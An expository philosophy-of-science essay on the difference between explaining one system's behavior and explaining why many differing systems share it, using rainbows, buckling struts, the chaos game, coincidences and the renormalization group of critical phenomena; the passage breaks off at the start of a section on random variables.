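# Explaining why many systems share a behavior and explaining why one system has it

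## The two questions and the terms needed to state them

Philosophers of science distinguish explaining why one system behaves as it does from explaining why many systems that differ in detail behave the same way. The distinction often comes up in physics, because very different materials can follow the same law. Philosophers have since applied it to biology and neuroscience, and it bears on claims that artificial neural networks of different designs end up alike. Much of the discussion goes back to Robert Batterman, a philosopher of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, whose simplest example is the rainbow.

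One question about a rainbow is why its bands have the spacings and intensities they do. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, suggests that the answer may have to mention the sizes and shapes of the drops in that particular shower. (RG stands for the renormalization group, a mathematical method from physics.) Those sizes and shapes vary a good deal between showers, depending on temperature and wind, yet the bands always form the same pattern. A second question is why rainbows share this pattern even though their drops differ. Batterman thinks it arguable that explaining every rainbow individually would leave this second question unanswered. Philosophers still dispute the point.

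### Explanandum, explanans, universality

The explanandum is the fact one sets out to explain, and the explanans is whatever one offers to explain it. Carl Hempel, whose theory of explanation is the starting point for most later ones, defined both terms precisely. In the basic case, as Cohnitz describes it in *Explanations are like salted peanuts*, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises. The explanandum is the conclusion, and the explanans is the set of premises, which must include at least one law of nature that the argument needs.

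Before Batterman, Hempel had already allowed general regularities as explananda alongside particular facts, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* likewise counts both particular events and repeatable patterns among the things people want explained. Batterman is interested in regularities that hold despite differences between the systems that share them. Rainbows, for example, are alike even though their drops differ. It is less puzzling that every sample of pure copper conducts electricity, because the samples themselves are much alike.

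When many systems share a behavior, the technical word for this is "universality." Batterman defines it broadly, as any pattern that recurs in physical systems even though their situations differ. Physicists often use the word more narrowly, for the behavior that fluids and magnets share near a critical point.

### Stating the questions exactly

With these terms the two questions take the following form.

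- **System question:** Why does system *a* have behavior *F*?
- **Class question:** Why do all members of class *K* have *F*, although they differ in details *D*?

In *The Devil in the Details* (2002), Batterman calls the two questions "type (i)" and "type (ii)" why-questions. According to Ross's *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015), a type (i) question is about why a phenomenon occurs in one particular circumstance, and a type (ii) question is about why it occurs generally, or in a number of different circumstances. Her example is neurons that fire slowly when they receive a weak current and speed up smoothly as the current grows. Rat hippocampal neurons, crustacean motor neurons and most neurons in the mammalian cortex all fire this way, though their molecular parts differ enormously. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels, and a single neuron typically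 has more than a dozen types of ion channel. To explain the firing of one rat neuron, a scientist would describe how that cell's channels open and close. That description is of little use in explaining why all these neurons fire alike, because the channels vary from cell to cell.

The class question has no definite answer until someone specifies *K*, *F* and *D*. For the rainbow, *K* might be the bows that sunlight makes in rain showers, *F* the pattern of the bands, and *D* the sizes and shapes of the drops. If *K* also includes bows in fog, whose droplets are far smaller than raindrops, its members no longer all share *F*, because a fogbow is broad and almost white.

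*F* also has to be defined carefully. A few faint extra bands are sometimes visible just inside a bright rainbow, and their spacing depends on the size of the drops. In the standard approximation, for round drops and light of a single color, the angle between neighboring bands varies as the drop's radius to the power −2/3, so halving the radius increases the spacing to about 1.6 times its former value. If *F* is the spacing in degrees, rainbows do not all have *F*. They do share the ratio of one gap to the next, and Batterman's references to the same spacings are best read in that sense.

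A why-question takes its explanandum for granted. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on explanation, reports a definition on which the explanandum is the presupposition of a why-question and the explanans is the answer to that question. By that definition, someone who asks why all rainbows have the same spacing in degrees has no explanandum, because the presupposition is false.

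*D* specifies the differences despite which the members of *K* are supposed to agree. All the bows in *K* come from fresh water, so an explanation may appeal to the way fresh water bends light. If *K* also included bows in sea spray, *D* would include the kind of water. Both the explanation and *F* would then have to change, because salt water bends light slightly more and makes a slightly smaller bow.

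*Explanation's Many Contrasts*, following the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, treats an explanandum, the thing to be explained, as a fact contrasted with alternatives that did not occur, which it calls foils. Hunger may explain why Adam ate the apple rather than leaving it on the tree without explaining why Adam, rather than Satan, ate it. In the rainbow example, the foil for the system question is this bow having different bands, and the foil for the class question is the pattern varying with the drops.

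The word "all" in the class question is sometimes too strong. Cohnitz discusses an example of Batterman's, the chaos game. A player marks the three corners of a triangle, numbers them, and starts at corner 1. The player rolls a three-sided die, puts a dot halfway between the present position and the corner whose number came up, and repeats from the new dot. After enough rolls the dots form a Sierpinski triangle, a figure with triangular holes at every scale. Here *K* is the set of plays of the game, *F* is the pattern, and *D* is the order in which the numbers came up. A record of every roll in one play, together with the physics of each throw, would explain how that drawing came about. The class question is why plays normally end in the same pattern. There are exceptions, since a die that lands on 1 every time never moves the player off the first corner. Such sequences are possible, but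 in the long run their probability is zero, so the class question here concerns nearly all members of *K*.

### The buckling strut

A strut is a bar that carries a load along its length. If the load on a straight strut keeps increasing, at some point, called the critical load, the strut buckles, or gives way sideways. NRICH's *Euler's Buckling Formula*, from a mathematics project at the University of Cambridge, recommends trying this with a matchstick. A footnote in McKenna's *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* credits Batterman's book with the philosophical use of the example. Someone who asks why a strut buckled may want the causal details of that event, or may want to know why struts in general buckle at a critical load.

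Leonhard Euler found the critical load in the eighteenth century, and the derivation is short. Take a strut of length *L* whose ends rest on pins, so that they can turn but cannot move sideways. Let *v*(*x*) be the sideways displacement at distance *x* from one end. When the strut bends a little, the load *P* produces a turning effect, or moment, of *Pv* at that point. The strut resists with a moment proportional to its curvature, −*Bv*″, where *B* is its bending stiffness. In equilibrium the moments are equal, which gives

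*Bv*″ + *Pv* = 0.

The general solution, as NRICH writes it, is *v* = *G* sin(*x*√(*P*/*B*)) + *H* cos(*x*√(*P*/*B*)), with constants *G* and *H*. The pins hold *v* at zero at both ends. At *x* = 0 this makes *H* zero. At *x* = *L* it means that the strut can stay bent only if *L*√(*P*/*B*) is a whole multiple of π. The smallest load that meets this condition is

*P* = π²*B*/*L*² = π²*EI*/*L*².

In the last step, *B* becomes *EI*. *E* is Young's modulus, which measures how strongly the material resists stretching and compression, and *I* depends only on the size and shape of the cross-section.

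Teaching notes from Glasgow Caledonian University list the main physical assumptions: the strut is initially straight, the load acts only along its axis, and the material is homogeneous. Together with the pinned ends, these assumptions determine which struts belong to *K*. Clear, straight-grained wood is homogeneous enough to qualify, unlike a plank with a big knot in the middle.

Two rods, one of steel and one of pine, are each a meter long and a centimeter square in cross-section. *E* is about 200 billion pascals for steel and about 10 billion for pine along the grain. Under the formula, the steel rod's critical load is about 1,640 newtons, the weight of two adults, and the pine rod's is about 82 newtons, the weight of a bucket of water.

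Why the steel rod buckled at 1,640 newtons is a system question. Answering it requires facts about that rod: its length, its cross-section, the stiffness of its steel, and the fact that its ends could turn. In Hempel's terms, these facts and Euler's formula are the explanans, and the load follows from them. If the explanandum is a more detailed event, such as the rod bowing to the left at noon, the answer requires more local facts, perhaps that the rod was already slightly bent and when someone added weights.

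The class question cannot be about 1,640 newtons, because the pine rod buckles at a twentieth of that. What the rods have in common appears when one rearranges the formula:

*PL*²/(*EI*) = π².

At the moment of buckling this quantity is the same for every strut in *K*, so it can serve as *F*. *D* then includes length, thickness and material. Answering the class question requires the fact that the material enters the derivation only through the stiffness, so no other difference between iron crystals and wood fibers affects the result. It does not require the value of *E* for any strut. Similarly, Hooker notes in a review of *The Devil in the Details* that for small swings a pendulum's frequency depends only on its length and on gravity, whatever its material.

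Hooker also complains that the book is ambiguous where Batterman writes of explaining "an instance of universality". The phrase could mean explaining the detailed motion of one system or explaining a case of a universal law, and Hooker thinks Batterman means the second. The question of why this steel strut buckles at the load Euler's formula gives is ambiguous in the same way. It mentions only one strut, but the person asking may want to know why the formula holds for struts of any material, which is a class question.

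Euler's derivation assumes that the resisting moment is proportional to curvature in both steel and wood. A further class question is why two materials with such different microscopic structures both follow this rule for small bends, so that one number, *E*, can replace the microscopic details. Here *K* is a range of solid materials, *F* is the proportional response to small deformations, and *D* is the microscopic structure. Euler's formula cannot answer this question because it depends on that response.

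### Two trained networks

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the design of the calculation, which engineers choose before training. For instance, a convolutional network passes small filters across an image, while a transformer processes each patch of the image using information from all the others. During training, a computer runs the network on a large collection of examples, called data, and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. A number called the seed fixes the random choices in this process, such as the starting weights, so two runs that differ only in their seed usually finish with different weights. Given an input, the trained network produces patterns of activity in its inner layers, called its representation of the input, and then produces an output.

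Suppose a convolutional network and a transformer have learned from the same photographs, and both label a picture of a husky in snow as a wolf. The system question about the transformer is why this network, with its particular weights, labels this picture "wolf". An answer might trace how the snow changes the activity in the middle layers and how that activity raises the score for "wolf". It might also cite the training photographs that led the transformer to associate snow with wolves.

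The class question is why both networks give the label "wolf" although they differ in architecture and weights. The data is not part of *D* here, so an answer can cite it. For example, nearly every wolf in the collection may have stood in snow. If the networks had learned from separate collections, the data would belong in *D*, and an answer would have to cite something common to both collections, such as photographers' habit of photographing wolves in winter.

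*F* could also be a representation, or the internal steps that lead from picture to label. Two networks can give the same labels without sharing either of these. Two networks are also a very small class, and an explanation that works for them may fail for a third architecture. Anyone who claims that networks in general agree therefore has to say which networks belong to *K*.

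## Whether explaining each system separately explains why they agree

Batterman needs only a couple of sentences to suggest that explaining every rainbow individually would not explain why rainbows share a pattern. Spelled out, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. A complete list of answers to the system questions contains a true explanation, for each member of *K*, of why that member has *F*.
2. These explanations rely on details in *D*, which differ from member to member.
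3. An answer to the class question has to explain why *F* stays the same when those details change.
4. The list could be complete and true even if nothing explained that, and the members agreed by luck.
5. So the list does not answer the class question.

Anyone who has the list and knows that it includes every member of *K* can deduce that they all have *F*, so the list is enough to prove the agreement. Whether it also explains the agreement depends on two points that philosophers have disputed, namely whether answering the class question takes more than a proof and whether good explanations of single systems really are full of details that vary.

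### The chaos game

Batterman argued the case in a 1992 paper, *Explanatory Instability*, using the chaos game. The player keeps jumping halfway toward a randomly chosen corner of a triangle. In nearly every play, the points form a Sierpinski triangle, and Batterman asks why these drawings all have the same fractal dimension. If you double the side of a square, the new square holds four copies of the old one, and since 4 = 2², the square has dimension 2. If you double the side of a Sierpinski triangle, the new one holds only three copies of the old one, so its dimension *d* satisfies 3 = 2ᵈ, which gives *d* = log 3/log 2, or about 1.585.

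The full causal history of one play of 10,000 rolls would explain every dot in the drawing, but hardly any of it applies to a second play, because the throws and the numbers are different.

The general argument starts from the rule that each roll moves the dot halfway to the corner with that number. A roll of 2 therefore puts the dot in the half-size triangle at corner 2, wherever it was before. The previous roll determines which corner of that half-size triangle the dot is in, and each earlier roll narrows its position in the same way. The last five rolls thus put the dot in one of 3⁵ = 243 small triangles, with sides 1/32 as long as the original's. No dot ever lands in a hole, because the player starts at a corner, which belongs to the figure, and a halfway jump from any point of the figure ends on the figure.

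Showing that the dots also fill the figure requires probability. Each of the 243 small triangles corresponds to one run of five rolls, such as 3, 1, 1, 2, 3. If the die is fair and the rolls are independent, that run has a 1 in 243 chance of coming up in any five rolls. The strong law of large numbers says that, with probability one, the share of independent trials with a given result approaches the probability of that result as the number of trials grows. So in the long run about one dot in 243 lands in each small triangle. After 10,000 rolls, each has about 41 dots on average, and the chance that any is still empty is less than one in a billion. The same reasoning works for runs of any other length, so the dots eventually fill in the figure at every scale.

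This argument covers almost all plays at once without using facts about any actual throw. The die doesn't even have to be fair, since one that lands on 1 half the time produces the same shape, with more dots near corner 1. Independence between rolls matters more. If a die could never land on the same number twice in a row, some of the small triangles would stay empty forever. Cohnitz mentions rolls that repeat 1, 2, 3 without end, where the dots close in on just three points. But the argument doesn't explain why the seventeenth dot of a particular play fell where it did.

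### The ideal explanatory text

Batterman was criticizing the philosopher Peter Railton's account of explanation. In *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, Railton (1981) describes an "ideal explanatory text" for the outcome of a causal process. It would give a law-based account of every link in the network of causes that led to the outcome, describing the mechanisms and deriving the laws at every level of analysis. Nobody could write one down, and if time is infinitely divisible it would be infinitely long, but people can supply parts of it. For Railton, saying that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock beside it contains uranium explains the clicking because it supplies a small part of the ideal text. The more uncertainty about the ideal text a remark removes, the more it explains.

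On this view, the ideal text for one play of the chaos game is the long history of its 10,000 throws. Railton allows laws of chance into an ideal text only where nature itself is chancy, as in radioactive decay, and Batterman assumes that a die obeys deterministic mechanics. So the probabilities in the law-of-large-numbers argument do not belong in the text. Batterman concludes that the text cannot explain why plays normally draw the same figure, and adding the texts for other plays would only add more histories.

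Railton had already discussed a similar case. Under fairly few constraints on its starting condition, a gas will, over infinite time, spend most of its time at or near equilibrium, whatever the exact initial positions and speeds of its molecules. Railton treats this insensitivity as a feature of the causal process, so learning about it teaches us something about the ideal text. He compares it to learning that, on a given explanation of the First World War, a world war would have come even without the attack in Sarajevo. According to Cohnitz, Batterman doubts that this works because he thinks the insensitivity is a feature of how starting conditions are distributed, not of the process.

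In the chaos game, each of them is partly right. If two plays have the same rolls but different starting points, the gap between their dots halves with every roll, so after ten rolls it is 1/1,024 of its original size. Someone who studied a single play closely enough could find this feature of the process. But the claim that nearly all plays fill the figure depends on a premise about which sequences of rolls dice tend to produce, and the history of one play does not include it. Railton accepts a similar limit for gases, writing that classical theory does not explain why starting conditions are of the kind that lead to the regularities people observe.

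### Cohnitz's reply

Cohnitz defends the ideal text by arguing that Batterman expected it to explain something it was not meant to explain. The versions Batterman discusses are for particular facts, such as the outcome of one play, whereas what plays normally do is a regularity. Hempel had a separate form of explanation for statistical regularities, which deduces the regularity from premises that include at least one statistical law. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, say more generally that one explains a regularity by bringing it under a more comprehensive one, as when Galileo's law of falling bodies is derived from Newton's laws and the mass and radius of the earth.

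Cohnitz also points out that the last step in Batterman's own model of explanation is an inference that *this* system will show the pattern, so the model too explains only a single play of the game. Cohnitz fixes this by dropping that step and generalizing over all plays.

That leaves the probabilities. If dice are deterministic, the chance that a given play will draw the figure is either 1 or 0, so the statement that plays draw it "with probability one" must be shorthand for something. Cohnitz considers three possibilities. The statement may be false, in which case there is nothing to explain. It may stand for a complicated law without probabilities, which would follow from other such laws. Or it may just report how often the figure has appeared, in which case, he says, the separate histories of the plays are enough to explain it.

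The reply saves Railton's account from refutation, but it grants most of what Batterman wanted. Cohnitz calls it "absolutely true" that connected explanations of single throws could never add up to the generalization about plays. If so, the class question needs its own explanation, whether or not we call that explanation an ideal text. Railton may have been willing to call it one, since he says his notion of explanatory information applies equally to particular and general facts.

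Reading the probability as shorthand for a law is more promising than it may look. One such law would be that any sequence of rolls containing every finite run fills the figure, which is true without exception and follows from the halving rule alone. Someone would still have to explain why real dice produce such sequences. Reading the probability as a report of frequencies is much less convincing. If a thousand people had played and all of them had drawn the figure, saying that a thousand histories explain this would assume what Batterman denies. Besides, he asked what plays normally do, which includes plays that nobody has made yet.

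### Separate answers and coincidence

Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, thinks that philosophers who argue about universality have often been asking different questions. He distinguishes three of these questions, using fluids and magnets near a critical point as examples. Their critical exponents are numbers that describe how quantities such as density or magnetization change as the systems approach that point.

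| Question | What needs explaining | What would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | System A has certain critical exponents, system B has the same ones, and so on to system E | A derivation of the exponents for A, another for B, and so on |
| Common | Systems A to E behave alike, or their differences are irrelevant to the behavior | Features that A to E share, with a demonstration that these suffice, or a demonstration that the differences are irrelevant |
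| Abstract | Agreement of this kind occurs generally | Paths in an abstract space of descriptions converge |

The specific question is a series of system questions, each asking why one system has the behavior. The common question is a class question, which asks why many systems share it. The abstract answer comes from the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages out small-scale detail. Franklin argues that this answer explains nothing about real systems until someone connects the abstract paths the method traces to those systems. Similarly, the claim that communities tend to share cultural practices would explain nothing about a particular community if nobody could show, even in principle, that that community shares any.

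Franklin's example is a traveler who goes from house to house in a foreign country. In every house, the youngest child sleeps in a bed that slopes down toward the head. One family says this will make the boy taller. Another says the extra blood will make the girl more intelligent, a third says it keeps the child's head cool, and a fourth says it is the only way to avoid being woken by the smell of dinner. Franklin expects the traveler to be dissatisfied with these answers and look for a single explanation.

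One suspects that the families are wrong about their own reasons, which makes the example less clear. Perhaps the custom is old and people invented the justifications later, in which case the traveler does not yet have true answers to the system questions. It is more instructive to assume that every family is right. Each then chose the bed independently for the reason it gives, so the traveler knows everything about why the children sleep that way, and the agreement is a coincidence. Franklin notes that a coincidence allows interesting answers to the specific question but no nontrivial answer to the common one.

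Coincidences occur even in mathematics, where every fact is necessary. The thirteenth digit of both π and *e* is 9, counting the digit before the decimal point. One can calculate each digit, but as far as anyone knows, nothing further explains why they match. Lange argues in *What Are Mathematical Coincidences?* that the parts of such a coincidence may even follow from the same facts, as long as no single explanation covers both.

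Compare a calculator keypad, with 7, 8, 9 in the top row and 1, 2, 3 in the bottom row. Type the three digits of any row, column or main diagonal in order and then type them backward, which gives numbers such as 123321 and 147741. There are sixteen of these numbers, and 37 divides every one. Sixteen long divisions would prove it, and anyone who stopped there might put it down to luck. But in each case the three digits have the form *a*, *a* + *s*, *a* + 2*s*, where *s* is the step from one key to the next, and the six-digit number therefore equals

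1221 × (91*a* + 10*s*).

Since 1221 is 3 × 11 × 37, the number must be divisible by 37. Here the list of separate answers is complete, each answer is a proof, and the class will have no new members, but the list still doesn't include the common reason. This seems a better argument for Batterman's conclusion than the chaos game, because it doesn't depend on any disputed claim about probability.

Bhogal's *Coincidences and the Grain of Explanation* distinguishes two propositions about events that one might want to explain. The particular proposition describes each event separately, and the matching proposition is only that they match. In an example he takes from the philosopher Tamar Lando, a boy throws a ball too high, and it bounces off one balcony onto another, striking the high A of a grand piano on each. The ball's trajectory explains very well why it hit each A. Bhogal thinks it is a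 bad explanation of why the two notes were the *same*, because they could have matched in many other ways, such as two low Gs, and the actual trajectory would explain none of those. He calls this a lack of robustness. On his account, a coincidence is a striking match that can be explained only in this overly specific way, so the matching proposition has a much worse explanation than the particular one.

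The case also shows that a common cause is not enough to rule out coincidence, since a single throw caused both notes. A common cause is not always necessary either. Bhogal points out that momentum is conserved in every collision anyone has observed, and that this doesn't seem like a coincidence because the collisions share a common law. Similarly, separate showers can produce rainbows without sharing any interesting cause, because light behaves the same way in all of them.

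Bhogal's example of a match that is not a coincidence comes from the eighteenth-century doctor John Arbuthnot, who found that more boys than girls had been born in London in each of the previous 82 years. Bhogal explains this by saying that boys die in infancy more often and evolution tends to produce equal numbers at maturity, so there is pressure for more boys at birth. He prefers this to tracing the physical causes of every birth, which one could do in principle. Arbuthnot did not have Bhogal's explanation, but he had good reason to think that there was one to find. If boys and girls had been equally likely to outnumber the other in any given year, the chance of boys doing so 82 years in a row would have been 1 in 2⁸², or about one in five million billion billion.

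Bhogal allows that the separate histories explain the match, but badly. Lando holds that in cases like the pianos the match has no explanation, and Bhogal suspects that this difference is little more than one of wording. De Rizzo (2021), in *Explaining coincidences*, rejects both accounts and defends a third, so there is no agreed definition of coincidence. The argument about lists doesn't need one. It requires only that things sometimes match by luck although each has its own explanation, which hardly anyone denies. Some class questions have no answer beyond the list of separate explanations, and the right reply to those is that the agreement is a coincidence.

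### Leaving out what makes no difference

A more serious objection is that an explanation of one system need not rely on details peculiar to it. Strevens, in *Depth*, holds that many causal influences affect a phenomenon without making a difference to whether it occurs, and that these do not belong in the explanation. For instance, the molecules in a gas collide, but the collisions make no difference to whether the gas obeys Boyle's law, which relates its pressure to its volume. According to a review of *Depth* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Strevens's account starts with an accurate causal model of the event and then extracts only the factors that make a difference. Roughly, this means making the model more abstract for as long as it still entails that the event occurs.

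In a play of the chaos game, if the event to be explained is that the dots reached all 243 small triangles, this treatment removes the order of the rolls from the explanation. It leaves the halving rule and the fact that every run of five came up. The explanation of the next play is then word for word the same. A reader given a list of such explanations would see the common reason by the second entry, but one entry would be enough, since it applies to any play that meets the same conditions. Similarly, removing the iron crystals and the wood fibers from the explanations of the buckling struts leaves Euler's derivation in both cases.

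So Strevens's account does seem to defeat the argument for some classes, but only if the entries explain *F* itself rather than something more detailed. An explanation of why a steel rod buckled at exactly 1,640 newtons has to keep the stiffness of steel, and an explanation of where each dot fell has to keep every roll. The entries must also be alike. If two shops close on the same day, one because of a burst pipe and the other because the owner is ill, removing detail won't make the explanations the same. One could combine them by saying that each shop had either a burst pipe or a sick owner, but Strevens's cohesion requirement is supposed to rule out such combinations. *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, by Hall, mainly criticizes two of Strevens's notions, cohesion and causal entailment.

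The failure is harmless with the shops, because there was no common reason to find, but it is not always harmless. In an example adapted from the philosopher Elliott Sober, all the children in a room can read at a certain level. One learned from her grandmother, another at school, another from comic books. All the children in the room read at that level because the school lets in only those who pass a reading test. The test did not cause any child's ability to read, so an explanation of that ability would not include it, however carefully someone removed the irrelevant parts. The common reason is how the children came to be in the class *K*, and a list of explanations of their reading leaves it out.

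Even where the abstraction succeeds, as in Euler's derivation, it cannot explain why steel and pine share the response to bending that the derivation relies on. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* agrees with Strevens that an explanation is incomplete if it appeals to a generalization with very different underpinnings without explaining how the generalization comes to hold. So even a list of the kind Strevens recommends can leave open a further class question, namely why the systems share a property on the list.

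Not everyone accepts that a good explanation has to be so sparse. Clarke, in *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, calls the notion of difference-making behind Strevens's account very restrictive and highly controversial. He also warns against confusing two benefits of abstraction, that an explanation covers more cases and that it gives a better understanding of a particular case. In his example, Eve hallucinates after taking 2,500 milligrams of mescaline, when anything over 1,000 would have been enough. Clarke thinks we learn more about Eve's own case from "over 1,000" than from the exact dose, because it conveys what would have happened at other doses. But the benefit comes from including the looser fact, so the exact dose can stay in. If Clarke is right, a list of good explanations may well contain the common reason among many other details,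 and someone would have to pick it out.

The physicist Michael Fisher raised a similar difficulty in a 1982 summer-school lecture that Batterman quotes. If a critical exponent depends only on a system's dimension and a number that describes its symmetry, Fisher said, the theorist's job is to explain why. Even if a large enough computer solved Schrödinger's equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, and the exponent came out as expected, he said, "one would still have no understanding of why this was the case."

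Fisher asserts this more than he argues for it, and the computer would be more useful than he suggests. A physicist could run it on many imaginary substances to check that the exponent changes with the dimension but not with the forces between molecules. That would be strong evidence about which details are irrelevant, but it would not explain why they are irrelevant. Strevens could agree, since on his account the computer's solution is only the raw material for an explanation and still contains the irrelevant details. But someone then has to work out how to remove them, and physicists could not do that for fluids and magnets near a critical point until they had the renormalization group.

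## How physics explains agreement among different systems near a critical point

A sealed vessel partly full of water contains liquid at the bottom and vapor above it. As the vessel gets hotter, the liquid becomes less dense and the vapor denser. If the vessel holds the right amount of water, the two densities meet at 647 K (374°C) and a pressure of about 22 million pascals, and the boundary between liquid and vapor disappears. This is water's critical point. Carbon dioxide has its critical point at a much lower temperature, about 304 K (31°C), but its two densities approach each other in the same way. Just below the critical temperature, both fluids obey the law

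liquid density − vapor density ∝ εᵝ,

where ε is the distance from the critical temperature, as a fraction of that temperature. The power β is one of the critical exponents, and for both fluids it is about 0.326. Moving a thousand times closer to the critical temperature therefore makes the density difference about 9.5 times smaller in either fluid. A magnet whose atoms can point only up or down along one axis loses its magnetization by the same law as it heats up, with the same β.

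The chemist E. A. Guggenheim published a famous graph of this kind of agreement in 1945. It plots the liquid and vapor densities of eight fluids (neon, argon, krypton, xenon, nitrogen, oxygen, carbon monoxide and methane) against temperature. When each density is divided by the fluid's critical density and each temperature by its critical temperature, all eight sets of points fall on one curve. Batterman rightly presents the graph as evidence of universality, but it shows more agreement than fluids in general have. At nine-tenths of the critical temperature, the difference between liquid and vapor density is about 1.6 times the critical density in argon and about 2.0 times in water. Water has the same exponent as argon but a different curve, so if the class *K* includes water, the shared behavior *F* has to be the exponent.

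### Which class superfluid helium belongs to

Batterman also gives a table of values of β, from data that the physicist Leo Kadanoff published in 1971. The last column below has current values.

| System | β in Batterman's table | Current value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field theory, which neglects fluctuations | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two-dimensional Ising magnet | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Carbon dioxide and xenon | 0.35 | 0.3264 |
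| Three-dimensional Ising magnet | 0.315 | 0.3264 |
| Superfluid helium | 0.359 | 0.3486 |

The Ising magnet is a model consisting of a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors. The current value of β for its three-dimensional version follows from two numbers that Chang, Dommes and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor*. Their method, the conformal bootstrap, uses consistency conditions that any theory without a characteristic length must meet, so it needs no model of a particular material. Computer simulations of spins on a grid give the same β to four digits. Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues calculated the value for helium in *The critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He* by combining simulations with series expansions.

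Batterman quotes Kadanoff's rule that a universality class depends on the dimension of the system and the symmetry of its ordered state. Under that rule, helium belongs in a different class from carbon dioxide, xenon and the three-dimensional magnet. But Batterman puts all four in a single class because their exponents agree "within experimental error," which was a reasonable reading of the older numbers.

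The relevant quantity is the order parameter, which is zero on one side of the transition and grows from zero on the other. For a fluid, it is a density difference, a single number that can be positive or negative. For helium, which begins to flow without friction at about 2.2 K, it is a quantum amplitude with a size and a phase, which can be any angle. *Carving out OPE space and precise O(2) model critical exponents* (Chester, Landry and colleagues, 2019) accordingly puts helium in a class with magnets whose atoms can point in any direction within a plane, and puts water in the Ising class.

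The difference is clearer in the specific heat than in β. Near the transition, the singular part of the specific heat varies as ε^(−α). In the Ising class α is about +0.110, so the specific heat grows without limit as the temperature approaches the critical value. For helium α is negative, so the specific heat rises to a sharp but finite peak. Lipa, Nissen and colleagues measured it in Earth orbit, which avoids the pressure differences that gravity causes within a sample, and got within two billionths of a degree of the transition. *Specific Heat of Liquid Helium in Zero Gravity very near the Lambda Point* reports their result, α = −0.0127 ± 0.0003.

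Theory does not quite match this measurement. Campostrini and colleagues calculated −0.0151 ± 0.0003, and Chester and colleagues used the bootstrap to confirm a gap of about eight times the experimental error. *Eliminating leading and subleading corrections to scaling* (2025), a simulation study, mentions another estimate from the helium transition that agrees with theory. Whatever causes the gap, it hardly affects the classification, because the Ising value is about fifty times further from the measurement than helium's theoretical value is.

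So two systems can have nearly equal values of β and still belong to different classes. Asking why water and helium have the same β assumes something false. *Explaining Universality* (Wu 2021) makes a similar mistake by listing iron and nickel with water. The atomic magnets in those metals can turn in any direction almost equally easily, and for magnets of that kind β is about 0.37.

### The renormalization group

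Well below the critical temperature, a molecule of water affects only molecules close to it. Near the critical point, the fluid contains droplets of liquid inside bubbles of vapor inside larger droplets, and molecules far apart become correlated because they lie in the same droplet. The correlation length, ξ, is roughly the size of the largest droplets, and it grows as ε^(−ν), where ν is another critical exponent. *Universality Reduced* (Franklin 2019) explains that droplets of every size appear because, at the critical point, turning liquid into vapor no longer takes latent heat and the fluid becomes extremely easy to compress, so nothing stops a bubble from growing. In some fluids the bubbles scatter so much light that the clear fluid turns milky.

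With so many molecules correlated, solving the equations for one fluid directly is hopeless. The renormalization group deals with the correlations a little at a time. Its starting point is the system's Hamiltonian, the formula that gives the energy of any arrangement of its parts. For the Ising magnet the formula contains a few numbers, called couplings, such as the strength with which neighboring spins tend to align. In the version that Kadanoff devised, one step goes like this:

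1. Divide the grid into blocks, for example squares of nine spins, and replace each block with one spin that points the way most of the nine do.
2. Shrink all lengths by the width of a block, *b*, which is 3 here, so that the new spins sit as close together as the old ones did.
3. Find the couplings that would make ordinary spins behave as these block spins do.

The result is a new Hamiltonian for a coarser version of the system. Repeating the step gives a series of Hamiltonians, which physicists picture as a path, or flow, through a space of possible Hamiltonians. A fixed point is a Hamiltonian that the step leaves unchanged. Since each step divides the correlation length ξ by *b*, ξ must be zero or infinite at a fixed point. The fixed point that matters for critical behavior has an infinite ξ.

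The next task is to see what the step does to Hamiltonians close to the fixed point. If *K* now stands for the list of couplings and *K*\* for their values at the fixed point, then for small differences

*K*′ − *K*\* ≈ *M*(*K* − *K*\*),

where *M* is a matrix. This is what physicists mean by linearizing. Certain combinations of the differences, the eigenvectors of *M*, only grow or shrink by a constant factor, the eigenvalue. One step with blocks of width *b*₁ followed by one with blocks of width *b*₂ must have the same effect as a single step with blocks of width *b*₁*b*₂, so the factor has to be a power of the width, *b*ʸ. If *y* is positive, the difference grows with each step and physicists call it relevant. If *y* is negative, the difference shrinks toward zero and is irrelevant. Differences with *y* = 0 are marginal and need closer study.

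The exponents follow from the eigenvalues. The distance from the critical temperature is a relevant difference, so a step turns ε into *b*ʸε while it turns ξ into ξ/*b*. If ξ varies as ε^(−ν), both can hold only if ν = 1/*y*. In the three-dimensional Ising class *y* is 1.587, which gives ν = 0.630. To get β, one also needs to know that the magnetization *m* of the original system equals *b*^(−*x*) times that of the blocked one, where *x* is 0.518:

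*m*(ε) = *b*^(−*x*) × *m*(*b*ʸε).

If *m* varies as εᵝ, the right-hand side contains an extra factor of *b*^(*y*β − *x*). That factor must equal 1 for every block width *b*, so β = *x*/*y* = 0.518/1.587, or 0.326.

An Ising system has two relevant differences from the fixed point. In a magnet, these are the temperature and the external magnetic field. In a fluid, an experimenter has to adjust the temperature and the pressure. Everything else that distinguishes water from carbon dioxide, such as the shapes of the molecules and the forces between them, contributes irrelevant differences, which shrink as the steps continue. The paths of the two fluids therefore approach the same fixed point, and near it the same matrix applies to both.

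This explains why different systems behave alike near a critical point, but not why water's critical temperature is 647 K. To explain that temperature, a physicist would have to put back the forces between water molecules, which determine it. Butterfield and Bouatta (2014), in *Renormalization for Philosophers*, remark that philosophers tend to think of explanation as accounting for an event, a law or, at most, one theory in terms of another. By working with a whole space of theories, physicists can deduce a feature that many of those theories share.

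### The same steps with random numbers

A simpler calculation has nearly all the same parts and can be done in full. It starts with a random variable *X* whose average is zero. The sum of two independent copies of *X*, divided by √2, becomes the new variable. Adding the copies corresponds to blocking, and dividing by √2 corresponds to rescaling.

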